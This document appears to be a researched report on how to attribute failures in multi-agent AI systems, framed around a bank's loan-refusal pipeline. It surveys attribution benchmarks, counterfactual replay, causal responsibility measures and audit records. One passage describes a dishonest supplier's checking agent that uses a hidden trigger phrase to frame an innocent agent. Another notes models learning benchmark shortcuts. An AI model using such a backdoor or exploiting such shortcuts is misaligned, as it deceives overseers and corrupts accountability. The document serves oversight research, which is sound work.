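|---|---|---|
| Compare the summary with the vote and the lending rules | Reading agent | Reading agent |
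| Also compare the summary with the payslips | Reading agent | Checking agent |

The two agents come from different companies, so the choice of rule determines which supplier the bank complains to. Under the earliest-error rule, a checking agent that approved everything would never be at fault for an upstream mistake. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the bank could clear the reading agent of blame for every misread payslip just by telling another agent to look for misreadings. An engineer who wants the cheapest repair may still prefer Chen and colleagues' rule, but anyone who wants to know where the false figure came from needs the earliest-error rule.

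TraceElephant contains 220 failures from three systems, with full traces that include what each agent received and wrote. An agent that could search the traces did best among the methods that only read them. When it was given the correct answer to the failed task, it named the right component in 65.9 per cent of cases and the right step in 30.3 per cent. Without that answer, the figures fell to 59.1 and 26.1 per cent.

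Hiding the agents' inputs cut these scores to about 56 and 19 per cent. Also hiding the system's description, including the agents' prompts and tools, cut them to 54 and 17 per cent. Chen and colleagues estimate that Who&When, which records only outputs, lacks enough information for a reliable verdict on at least 21 per cent of its failures. A bank whose suppliers keep their agents' instructions secret would have the same problem.

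Being able to rerun the system raised the score for identifying the step only slightly, from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent, or about seven more failures out of 220. It hardly changed the score for identifying the component. However, the method made only limited use of rerunning. It first picked suspects by reading the trace, and *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that the method then observed only three further steps after changing a suspect's input.

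### Scores in late 2026

On Who&When, the best methods' accuracy at finding the step that caused the failure has more than tripled. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards through the handovers between agents, so that the model mostly reads steps that contributed to the result. This method found the right step in 46.7 per cent of cases with GLM-5.3-Flash and 46.2 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Part of the improvement comes from better models, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right step in 28.3 per cent of cases when it read the whole log at once.

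Luo and colleagues gave the models the correct answer to each failed task. Guo and colleagues did not, and also found the right step in 86 of the 184 cases, using a model called Jev that returns probabilities for a fixed list of options. Their method checks whether an agent faithfully used the information it received, to distinguish an agent that introduced an error from one that passed it on. In one run, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carried through to the final answer. An investigator who knew that the answer came from the program would have looked for the error in the wrong place.

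Failures are much harder to trace in longer runs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected 1,140 failures that arose in ordinary use of agents on coding, travel and web tasks. The runs average 156 steps, and a typical one continues for 48 steps after the decisive error. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five earlier methods found the step where that error occurred in 13.2 per cent of cases. Their own method found it in 24.1 per cent. It named the right agent in 51.1 per cent, though always naming the most common culprit for each type of task would be right in 40.3 per cent. Luo and colleagues, using GLM-5.3-Flash on the same runs, found the step in 23.6 per cent.

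*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids human annotation by constructing its 12,326 failures. It replays the first part of a successful run exactly, inserts an error at one step and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* keeps only the cases in which the error turned success into failure, so the decisive step is known by design.

| Benchmark | Source of failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
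|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural | Best scores in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Natural | Luo and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | Chen and colleagues, trace only | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| LongRCA | Natural | Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| *Who&When Pro*, one of its systems | Inserted | Guo and colleagues, Jev | 84.0% | 80.9% |

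The high scores in the last row may overstate how well methods find natural errors, because inserted errors can leave marks that natural ones do not. Scores on the benchmark's single-agent runs are so close to the maximum that *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves those runs out. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studied 311 of the benchmark's runs, in which an agent plays a text game. In all but one, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error, so a program could find the error by picking the last step with any reasoning, without reading it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which did not use this shortcut, scored between 56 and 59 per cent.

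Xu and Gao then trained small open models on the benchmark's labels. The models scored almost 100 per cent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning after the error. Only one of the benchmark's systems has this flaw, and Guo and colleagues removed similar clues from the runs they used. In the system in the table's last row, one log field had revealed the inserted step in 636 of 811 runs.

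A second test set, AFTraj, allows a more direct comparison because it contains both inserted and natural errors. A simple classifier that read each turn without the earlier ones found 65.7 per cent of the inserted errors but only 20.0 per cent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1 per cent of the inserted errors and 54.5 per cent of the natural ones. The two kinds came from different types of task, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the scores on natural failures are the safer guide for a bank. They suggest that a model reading a trace would find the faulty step a little under half the time in short runs and about a quarter of the time in long ones.

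### Rerunning the chain with one step changed

The definition of a decisive error concerns what would have happened after a correction, and a model that only reads the trace has to guess this. Counterfactual replay means running a recorded process again with one step changed, to see whether the outcome changes. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a procedure for doing this with agents whose choices are partly random:

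1. Restore everything the agent had in front of it at step k, including its instructions, tools and message history, and keep all earlier actions as they were.
2. Let the same model choose its action at step k again. This is called resampling.
3. Let the run continue to its end, with the agents choosing every later step afresh, and score the outcome.
4. Repeat this many times and record how often the outcome is bad.
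5. Compare that share with the original run, add a confidence interval, and move on to the next step.

Since the original outcome was bad, the effect of step k is

Eₖ = 1 − P(bad outcome | step k resampled)

Suppose the reading agent first sorts the uploaded documents, which makes no difference to the decision, and then writes the summary. It misreads the blurred digit in 30 per cent of attempts. The scoring models always give the same votes for the same figures. The checking agent has its original instructions and never opens the payslips.

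| Resampled step | Applications refused | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the documents | 30% | 70 points |
| Writing the summary | 30% | 70 points |
| Vote | 100% | 0 |
| Final check | 100% | 0 |

Sorting appears to matter as much as the summary because rerunning from the sorting step also gives the agent another chance to read the payslip. This inflates the apparent effect of every step before the real mistake. Shah therefore looks for the latest step whose effect is still clearly above zero, which he calls the point of commitment. In the example, that step is the summary.

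This rule does not always give the same answer as the earliest-error rule. If the checking agent has instructions to consult the payslips and would catch the misreading in 40 per cent of reruns, the final check becomes the latest step with an effect, and the checking agent gets the blame. The answer can also depend on how many reruns the investigator can afford. If the checking agent would catch the misreading only once in a hundred attempts, 20 reruns will probably show no effect, but several thousand will, and the blame will then move to the checking agent.

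Resampling also cannot detect a mistake that an agent makes every time. If the reading agent always reads this blurred 3 as a 2, all four steps in the table will lead to refusal in every rerun. The investigator then has to know the right figure and put it into the summary. Shah's tool allows this, and can also replace the result of an agent's tool call, edit the message history or switch to another model from a given step onwards.

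The computation needed rises quickly with the length of the run. Resampling each step of a 50-step run 20 times takes 1,000 continuations, each about half as long as the run on average. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports using 240 to 384 reruns for individual coding runs of 47 to 100 steps. *AgenTracer* avoids repeating this work for every new failure. It uses replay and inserted errors to label a large set of failures once, then trains a small model on the labels to diagnose new failures from their traces. On Who&When, this model did better than much larger ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Given Xu and Gao's results, a buyer of any such model should check whether it has learned to recognise mistakes or only signs of the method that produced them.

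Shah tested the procedure on artificial runs with a known cause, and it found the right step. He does not cover real tools with lasting effects. A bank would need to replay a file on a copy of its systems to avoid sending a second refusal letter. It would also need its suppliers to keep the old versions of their agents available.

### Testing whether the proposed repair works

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to evaluate models that investigate failures. The researchers built a simulated office for an online shop, in which small AI agents handled refunds, recalls and similar work, and selected 62 failures that the agents tended to repeat. A second model read each failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The researchers then restored the office to its state just before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue from there in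 five separate runs.

They also replayed the agent's original action at the same step five times, as a placebo. The score is the difference:

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The placebo matters because agents sometimes succeed on a second try without help. When the researchers replayed the original action at randomly chosen steps, 27.7 per cent of the continuations succeeded.

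None of the 13 models tested was clearly better than any other, because the margins of uncertainty were about ten points either way. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 48.4, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 36.1. The Anthropic models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, which raised Claude Haiku 5.5's score by 15 points in a separate test. So current models can repair roughly half of such failures with a single action, at least in this simulated office and with small agents.

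One 44-step run shows how this differs from finding the origin of a failure, because changes at two different steps counted as good answers. The agent had handled a customer's late deliveries and sent an incomplete email. Nine of the 13 models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five for the placebo. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five attempts, compared with none for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42, which made matters worse.

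Canale and Soulis defend this feature. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, the operator can either make it read the policy or correct the payment, and mainly wants a correction that works. That is enough for a repair team, but a bank deciding whether to complain to the company responsible for reading or the one responsible for checking still needs a rule for choosing between two effective repairs.

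In the same experiment, four of the models also supervised the failing runs live, without knowing how they would end, and could step in once before an irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it examined the failures afterwards but only 30.6 live. The other three showed no clear gap. For at least one model, mistakes were harder to stop live than to repair in hindsight, which is a reason for caution about blaming a checking agent for everything it let through.

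Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who claims an agent failed because of something in its history should test the claim by replay, which means restoring the agent to that point, changing only the part of the history in question and letting it continue. They would accept a less demanding method if it had already been validated against such tests. Their main argument is that a finished log cannot show what caused a failure and what merely occurred alongside it.

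They add that a restored state may not match the original. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, restored each one five times, and compared the results with the original run. The five copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved files had left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

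These tests show that agreement between copies is not enough, but not how much the problem distorts verdicts in practice. They used a fixed program in place of the agent, and the path to the final result changed but the result did not. An outside investigator of the loan refusal could apply the lesson by first replaying the file unchanged and checking whether the refusal comes back as often as it should.

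### Failures with no single culprit

All of this work may be looking for a single correct answer that often does not exist, according to *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026). For that study, three experts independently labelled every step of 289 runs, and they disagreed about which steps had caused the failure in up to about 60 per cent of cases. In one example, an analyst who thinks the agents should have searched the web first blames an early step, while another, who sees nothing wrong with starting from code, blames a later one. Both have read the log correctly but disagree about what a good run would have looked like, so more careful reading would not settle the matter.

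Other studies also found disagreement, though not always as much. When two of the 22 students who annotated LongRCA labelled the same run, they named the same agent 66.1 per cent of the time and the same step 40.3 per cent of the time. In more than a third of the pairs, the two labels were over 20 steps apart. Chen and colleagues report agreement of 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A model that finds 24 per cent of the steps in LongRCA looks less weak given that the students agreed with each other on 40 per cent. However, the benchmark's final labels are probably better than a single student's, because two experts reviewed the disagreements.

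Some failures would have no single culprit even if everyone agreed on what each agent should have done. For example, the reading agent leaves a freelancer's income blank, and the scoring models treat the blank as zero. Correcting either convention would have saved the application, so if both count as mistakes, both are decisive. The earliest-error rule breaks the tie by selecting the reading agent because it acted first, but that is no reason to think the reading company was more at fault.

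The opposite case is a bigger problem for the definition. Suppose the reading agent misreads the income and also counts a debt twice, and either mistake alone is enough for a refusal. Correcting only one changes nothing, so the run contains no decisive error, although it contains two serious ones. Something similar may explain why five of Canale and Soulis' 62 failures could not be repaired with one action by any of the 13 models. *VERSE* (2026) also reports that inserting two faults into successful runs made 81 per cent of them fail, more than either fault did alone.

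One way researchers have answered the objection is to ask a broader question. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, people sorted failures on a programming benchmark into general categories, such as a mistake by the agent or a defect in the task, and agreed almost perfectly (0.929 on a scale like the one above). An AI judge that could run the code came close, at 0.833. The bank could probably get similar agreement on whether the fault lay in the applicant's scan or in its own system, but it still would not know which supplier to call.

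Another reply is to look for joint causes directly. Shah's tool can compute Shapley values for how much each step of a run contributed to the outcome. In an artificial run that failed only if two steps both went wrong, it gave them nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45. Equal shares in causing a failure don't settle whether responsibility should also be equal.

Yeonjun In and colleagues propose recording the disagreement among experts. They rank each step by the share of experts who blame it, so that a step all three blame is repaired first. They also found that language models, when asked several times, vary in their answers much as the experts do, and conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. This explains at most part of the models' poor results. Accepting several answers makes it easier to be marked correct, and reruns have shown that some diagnoses are wrong,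 as when changing the refund reduced successes from three out of five to none.

For the freelancers, the most useful finding would list both corrections, filling in the blank field and treating a blank as missing information, and give the result of rerunning the system with each. The bank could then make the cheaper change, even if the two suppliers still disagreed about whose mistake it was.

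## How should responsibility be divided when several components contributed?

The two suppliers behind the freelancers' refusals could each correctly point out that the applications would have succeeded if the other had treated blank fields differently. Dividing responsibility between them first requires establishing which components contributed. The usual legal method is to consider whether the harm would have happened without a given contribution. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes this method, called the but-for test, as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law, the law of civil wrongs. The test works for the freelancers because it identifies both suppliers' treatment of blank fields as causes, but it fails in several cases that easily arise in combined systems.

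### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose all three scoring models vote to refuse. If any one had approved, the vote would still have been two to one for refusal. No model's vote passes the test, although the three votes together produced the refusal. Halpern gives the example of a forest fire started by both lightning and an arsonist's match, either of which alone would have burned the forest. The definition of a decisive error has the same weakness.

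The test also fails when one cause produces the result before another can. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it first, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw fails the test even though it broke the bottle. The bank would have the same problem if it sent urgent files to the language model and the three voters at the same time and acted on whichever refusal arrived first.

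The test identifies too many causes when applied to omissions. Suppose a doctor forgets to treat a patient, who stays ill. The patient would have recovered if the doctor had remembered, but also if any of the other 99 doctors in the hospital had given the treatment. Similarly, the applicant would have got her loan if the checking agent had opened the payslips, or if a cashier at the bank had happened to look at them.

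### Causes in a structural model

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause", meaning a cause of one particular event, that deals with the fire and the bottle. It uses a structural model, which describes a situation with variables and gives an equation for each variable that depends on others. For the fire, let L, M and F be 1 if there is lightning, a dropped match and a fire, and 0 otherwise. If either the lightning or the match is enough, the equation is F = max(L, M). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is F = min(L, M). To work out what would have happened without the match, one can set M to 0 and leave the other equations unchanged.

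In the version that Halpern presents, an event X is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some change to the other variables under which the outcome depends on X, so that it occurs with X and not without it. With X, it must still occur if variables on the path from X to the outcome keep the values they really had.
3. X contains nothing superfluous. "Dropping a match and sneezing" is not a cause of the fire, because dropping the match is enough.

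If model C had approved instead of joining the unanimous refusal, model A's vote would have decided the outcome, so A's refusal is a cause. The same argument applies to B and C.

The second part of condition 2 rules out Billy's throw as a cause. The model needs a variable for whether his rock hits the intact bottle, and in fact it did not. Billy's throw is decisive only if we imagine that Suzy does not throw. The condition then requires the bottle to shatter even though Billy's rock still misses it, which is impossible. According to Halpern, showing in practice that one event rather than another was the cause takes a fact that would otherwise have been different, such as the side on which a bullet entered. For the bank, that fact might be a timestamp showing which refusal it acted on.

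In 2015 Halpern simplified the definition. In the newer version, investigators may hold other variables only at their actual values, and a cause can consist of several events. Any two of the three votes then form a cause of the unanimous refusal, so each vote is part of a cause.

The answer still depends on how someone builds the causal model. In an example Halpern takes from the legal literature, one polluter discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. If the first polluter could only have released all 15 units or none, the second polluter's discharge is not a cause. If the first could have released 4 units, the second's discharge is a cause, because those 4 units would have caused injury only with the second's 13 added. The same question arises when a system averages scores from several AI models, since one very low score may be enough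 for a refusal whatever the other models return. Halpern considers this dependence on the causal model an advantage, because the dispute then becomes which causal model best describes the facts.

The NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", is a legal test of causation that needs no equations. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described it, and the legal scholar Richard Wright worked it out in detail under that name. An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without that event. The refusals by A and B were together enough for the system to refuse, and B's alone was not, so A's refusal is a cause.

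Halpern objects that the test never defines "enough". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoned tea seems to be enough for her death, which would make Claire's act a cause. Wright answers that the set of conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern replies that this adds nothing, because someone who has drunk the tea dies whether or not she is alive at that moment.

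The dispute matters little for a vote, since the voting rule specifies exactly which sets of votes are enough. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, also prove that NESS and Halpern's newer definition identify the same causes in a broad class of cases. In these cases, the model already leaves out anything that never took effect, such as Claire's poison, and adding another harmful event never prevents the harm. A vote fits this description, because one more "refuse" never turns a refusal into an approval.

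### Degrees of responsibility and shares

All these definitions treat causation as all or nothing. Each voter is a cause of an 11–0 election victory just as much as of a 6–5 victory, though the second result was much closer to depending on any one of them. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure in 2004 that captures the difference:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

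An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event alone. An event that is not a cause has a degree of zero. After an 11–0 win, five other voters must switch before one vote decides the election, so each voter's degree is 1/6. After a 6–5 win, every vote for the winner is decisive and has a degree of 1.

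The Shapley formula gives a different kind of answer if we treat the models, instead of the applicant's facts, as the contributors. Let v(S) be 1 if the system refuses when the models in S vote as they did and the others approve, and 0 otherwise. If all three models refuse, the second to join S always changes the result to a refusal. Each model comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a share of 1/3. If A and B refuse and C approves, the result changes when the later of A and B joins, so A and B get 1/2 each and C gets nothing.

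| Vote | Degree of each majority member | Total of the degrees | Shapley share of each majority member | Total of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2–1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 11/6 | 1/11 | 1 |
| 6–5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 | 1 |

The shares always total one because, in every order of joining, the models' contributions add up to the whole change from approval to refusal, and averaging over the orders preserves that total. The degrees can total more than one because each comes from a separate imagined case. After a 2–1 vote, for example, either A or B alone could have prevented the refusal, so each has a degree of 1.

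A degree therefore measures how close a component came to deciding the outcome. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to assess fault tolerance, since a system in which no component has a high degree can survive several failures. If a unanimous refusal was wrong, the degree of 1/2 means that correcting one model would not have reversed it. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes a similar use at Intel, where a program for checking circuit designs used approximate degrees to choose which parts to fill in first. This gave better results than choosing by hand.

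Shares are better suited to splitting a fixed amount. Suppose three companies each owned one of the scoring models, and the bank wanted to recover £900 of compensation from them. It could charge each company £300 after a unanimous vote, or charge the two whose models were in the majority £450 each after a 2–1 vote.

However, shares depend on how one counts the components. In the original refusal, the misread income and the votes of A and B were all necessary, so if the reading agent also counts as a contributor, each of the three has a share of 1/3. The scoring company owns both A and B, so it would carry two thirds of the responsibility, although its models handled the false figure properly. If it had merged A and B into one model with two votes, its share would have fallen to a half. Each component's degree of responsibility would be 1 in either case, but degrees don't distinguish the component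 that made the mistake from those that did not.

Halpern admits that the measure is naive. Suppose one voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls a single vote, and both support the winner. If the large voter can split its votes, the small one has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because a 500–500 split would have made the single vote decisive. He mentions several alternatives, such as giving voters different weights or counting how many different changes would make a vote decisive. Chockler cites psychological research in which people's judgements of responsibility broadly matched the measure. Halpern cites evidence that people also consider how many ways an action could have become decisive, which the formula ignores.

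### What a component could have known

A degree of responsibility assumes that all the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame for what someone could expect before acting:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

A person's degree of blame is the sum of their degrees of responsibility in every situation they considered possible, each weighted by how likely they thought it was. In one example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought every rifle was equally likely to be the loaded one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

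A scoring model has no settled beliefs, so for the loan system it makes more sense to base blame on what the company behind the model knew. Suppose that when one of its models refuses a file, the company sees a 4 per cent chance that a false figure has led to a wrongful refusal. In half of those cases, the model's vote would be decisive, giving it a degree of responsibility of 1. In the other half, it would be one of three votes to refuse, giving it a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The company's degree of blame is 0.02 × 1 + 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.03, even if the vote later proves to have been decisive. If the bank had warned the company that blurred scans raise the chance to 40 per cent, the degree of blame for refusing a file with a blurred scan would be 0.3.

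Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Given what the doctor believed, the degree of blame is zero. A lawyer would argue that the doctor should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure, and given what the doctor would then have believed, the degree is high. Chockler and Halpern's formula can be applied to either set of beliefs, so a court still has to choose which to use.

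Chockler and colleagues applied this approach to the case of Baby P, a child who died after abuse that social services and an examining doctor had missed. They modelled what each party knew and tried to quantify its blame. Chockler presents this as a way to guide a legal inquiry, but acknowledges that the legal system does not use these definitions.

### Agents that react to one another

Agents in a chain respond to what earlier agents did, unlike the bank's scoring models. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) show in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that this can make the older definitions give misleading results. The processes in the title are a standard mathematical description of several agents, each with only part of the information, acting over a series of steps.

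In one of their examples, a bodyguard can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, and the victim dies from the wine. Halpern's newer definition lets us hold the assassin's choice of wine fixed. An antidote in the wine would then have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. The bank's checking agent would be in the bodyguard's position if a fraudster could see which document it inspected and always forged another one.

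Triantafyllou and colleagues add two requirements. First, an agent's action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined alternative. Second, the cause and any background changes must together contain nothing unnecessary. The bodyguard's choice fails the second requirement because changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim.

Their measure also corrects a strange feature of the degree of responsibility, which can rate a more determined wrongdoer as less responsible. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a drink and takes the first. If the assassin would have used the second chance after missing the first, two changes are needed to save the victim, and the degree falls from 1 to 1/2. Their measure doesn't count mistakes the agent itself would have made, so the degree is 1 either way. Likewise, a reading agent that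 misread a payslip is not rated less responsible just because it would have misread it on a second attempt too.

In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, the largest total change the corrections made to the players' degrees of responsibility was between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on which measure the researchers used. These calculations assume a fully known causal model. When agents act partly at random, several models can fit the same behaviour but give different results for what would have happened otherwise.

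### Separating cause from breach of duty

Du and Chen built Audita to apply these ideas to failures in groups of AI agents and robots. It works in five steps:

1. Each agent signs its messages. A message lists the earlier messages it responds to and the effect it should have, and a sealed log makes later changes detectable.
2. Someone states the harm as a condition that a program can test, such as "the bank refused an applicant whose payslips met its income rule".
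3. The software discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome, as Billy's rock never reached the intact bottle.
4. It finds the smallest sets of remaining messages whose removal would have prevented the harm, and gives each agent a degree of responsibility.
5. It reruns the events without each proposed cause, and reports the cause only if the harm becomes less likely by a set margin.

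A separate check establishes whether each agent breached a duty that someone had registered for it. Du and Chen take this structure from the law of negligence, which treats duty, breach, causation and harm as distinct questions. Audita finds an agent culpable only if it both breached a duty and helped to cause the harm. For the original refusal, with A and B voting against the applicant, the findings might look like this:

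| Component | Degree | Breach of duty | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading agent, told to copy figures correctly | 1 | Yes | Culpable |
| Models A and B | 1 each | No | Involved |
| Model C | 0 | No | Not involved |
| Checking agent, original instructions | 1 | No | Involved |
| Checking agent, also told to consult the payslips | 1 | Yes | Culpable |

With the stricter instructions, both the reading agent and the checking agent are culpable. The bank doesn't have to choose between a rule that blames the earliest error and one that blames the missed check, as it would with a benchmark that allows only one culprit.

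The separation also protects innocent agents from being framed. A dishonest supplier could program its checking agent to clear wrongful refusals only when the summary contains a certain harmless phrase, and to refer all other files to staff. The refusal would not have gone out without the summary, so the reading agent has a degree of 1 even if every figure it wrote was right. In another attack, the dishonest agent removes a second danger that would have made the harm certain. It does not cause the harm itself, but the outcome now depends only on an innocent agent's action.

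In 600 simulated incidents, such attacks always raised the innocent agent's degree to 1, but Audita never found that agent culpable. Audita defines culpability as requiring a breach in the agent's own signed conduct, so the simulations mainly confirm that the software follows this rule. Audita can also identify the attacker by replacing the attacker's behaviour with a standard declared in advance and checking whether the innocent agent's involvement disappears.

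Du and Chen prove that if careful agents sometimes make honest mistakes, no standard applied to the record alone can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every wrong answer that caused harm. An honest mistake would have to both pass and fail the same check. Suppose the reading agent's only duty was to read each figure twice and report any disagreement, and it read the blurred 3 as a 2 both times. Audita would then find nobody culpable for the refusal. Under a duty to copy the figure correctly, the mistake would be a breach, but whoever checks for that breach must first read the payslip correctly.

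The guarantees depend on three assumptions:

- Investigators can rerun every component exactly. For models that a supplier hosts, Audita can only estimate how much a cause raised the risk. Most of the bank's components are probably in this category.
- Agents influence one another only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31 per cent of the coordination off the record, Audita missed responsibility amounting to 0.157 on their scale, though it did not shift any of it onto other agents.
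- Nobody steals a signing key, so a signature shows who really sent a message.

Computing time is also a limit, since it roughly doubles with each extra message that might be part of a cause, from about a second for 8 messages to a minute for 14. At that rate, 30 messages would take about seven weeks. Chockler notes that full calculations of responsibility are feasible only for very small systems, but become manageable if investigators look only for causes above a chosen degree of responsibility.

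### How much do Audita's scores prove?

Du and Chen tested Audita on a group of language-model agents that solved school-level maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. A planner passed each problem to three solvers, an aggregator combined their answers by a declared rule, and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen inserted faults and compared the degrees of responsibility each method assigned with reference degrees. A method's error is the total difference between the two sets, so a method that assigns zero to two agents whose reference degrees are each 1/2 has an error of 1.

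| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language model that names one culprit | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita, with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

A low error in this test shows agreement with a particular idea of negligence, because the reference answers use Audita's own definition of responsibility, which combines Chockler and Halpern's degrees with a requirement that the agent breached a duty. Without its duties, Audita does no better than the method of changing one step at a time, so its whole advantage over that method comes from a rule that the reference answers share. The version that could see the correct answers scored slightly worse than the one that could not, because it treated honest mistakes as breaches and the reference answers did not.

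Another of the researchers' results has the same problem. In 138 of 145 failures, the reference answers held a solver and the aggregator jointly responsible, so any method that names one culprit would be wrong nearly every time. But the aggregator counts as jointly responsible largely because the researchers gave it a duty that, if fulfilled, would have prevented the failure.

Audita did not always do best, even though it shared a definition with the reference answers. With the smallest language model, its error was 0.111, compared with 0.041 for Shapley values. The researchers also used Who&When, which Yiran Chen had helped to create but whose labels follow the earliest-error rule. A reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 40.8 per cent of those cases, while the same language model managed 41.3 to 51.1 per cent by simply judging the logs. The comparison is unfair to Audita, because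 nobody can rerun those logs and so the reduced version had to work without replay. Still, Audita has not yet shown an advantage under a different definition.

Du and Chen also created simulated robot accidents and used separately written code to produce reference answers. Audita's answers matched these exactly, which shows that the software calculates what the definition requires. A more useful test used 300 simulated accidents that no agent had caused. Audita assigned no responsibility in any of them, while the language-model judge selected a responsible agent every time, even though its instructions allowed the answer "NONE". This finding hardly depends on how one defines responsibility. However, the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an old model by late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

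To make the simulations realistic, the researchers drew on 42 public records of robot accidents, none of which had two causes that were each sufficient alone. Such cases are routine in voting systems, because every unanimous verdict is one. A bank that uses an ensemble therefore needs a method for handling them more than a factory does.

### Deciding what each component should have done

When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8 per cent of incidents. They conclude that anyone who reports a verdict should also state the standard used. The choice of duties, which no formula supplies, can therefore matter more than the choice of formula.

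In the hospital example, nothing in the equations distinguishes the doctor who forgot the patient from the 99 others who also failed to treat him. Halpern separates them by adding a judgement about what is normal, since doctors do not usually treat patients assigned to someone else. He notes that the law draws such norms from legislation, contracts and what a reasonable person would do. For example, when a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash, a court may treat the belt as a cause of death if it fell below the legal standard, but blame the force of the crash if the belt met the standard.

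For the loan system, dividing responsibility would start with the contracts and instructions. The reading company may have promised accurate summaries, or only a certain accuracy on legible scans. The scoring company may have promised only to score the figures it receives. The checking agent followed its original instructions, which did not mention the payslips.

If no component had the job of comparing the summary with the payslips, it was presumably the bank that decided to build the system that way. The bank is not a component, so it gets no degree of responsibility unless the model includes its decision. Halpern makes a similar point about a drunk 18-year-old who dies on a sharp bend, where a road engineer will include the bend in the model and a politician will include the legal drinking age. If we add a variable for whether the bank orders a payslip check, and such a check would have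 caught the error, the bank's omission has a degree of responsibility of 1. Whether the omission was also a breach depends on what a careful lender would have checked before refusing someone a loan.

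## What records would let an outsider reconstruct the decision?

Suppose a regulator investigates the refusal some months later. She has never seen the system and has only the records that the bank and its suppliers stored. The table lists what those records would have to contain and what she could not find out without each item.

| Item | Example from the refused application | Question she could not answer without it |
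|---|---|---|
| Component versions | The release of the reading agent in use that day | Is the version that made the mistake still in use? |
| Route taken | Sent to the three voting models | Which models scored the applicant? |
| Each component's inputs | The scanned payslip as the reading agent received it | Did the agent misread a clear document or guess at an illegible one? |
| Each component's outputs | An income of £2,400, then two votes to refuse | Where did the false figure first appear? |
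| Tool results | The text that a scanning program extracted from the payslip | Did the agent make the mistake, or copy it from a tool? |
| Human approvals | None, because the checking agent cleared the file | Did a person review the refusal, and what did they see? |
| Firm behind each agent | The reading company's legal name | Whom can she question? |

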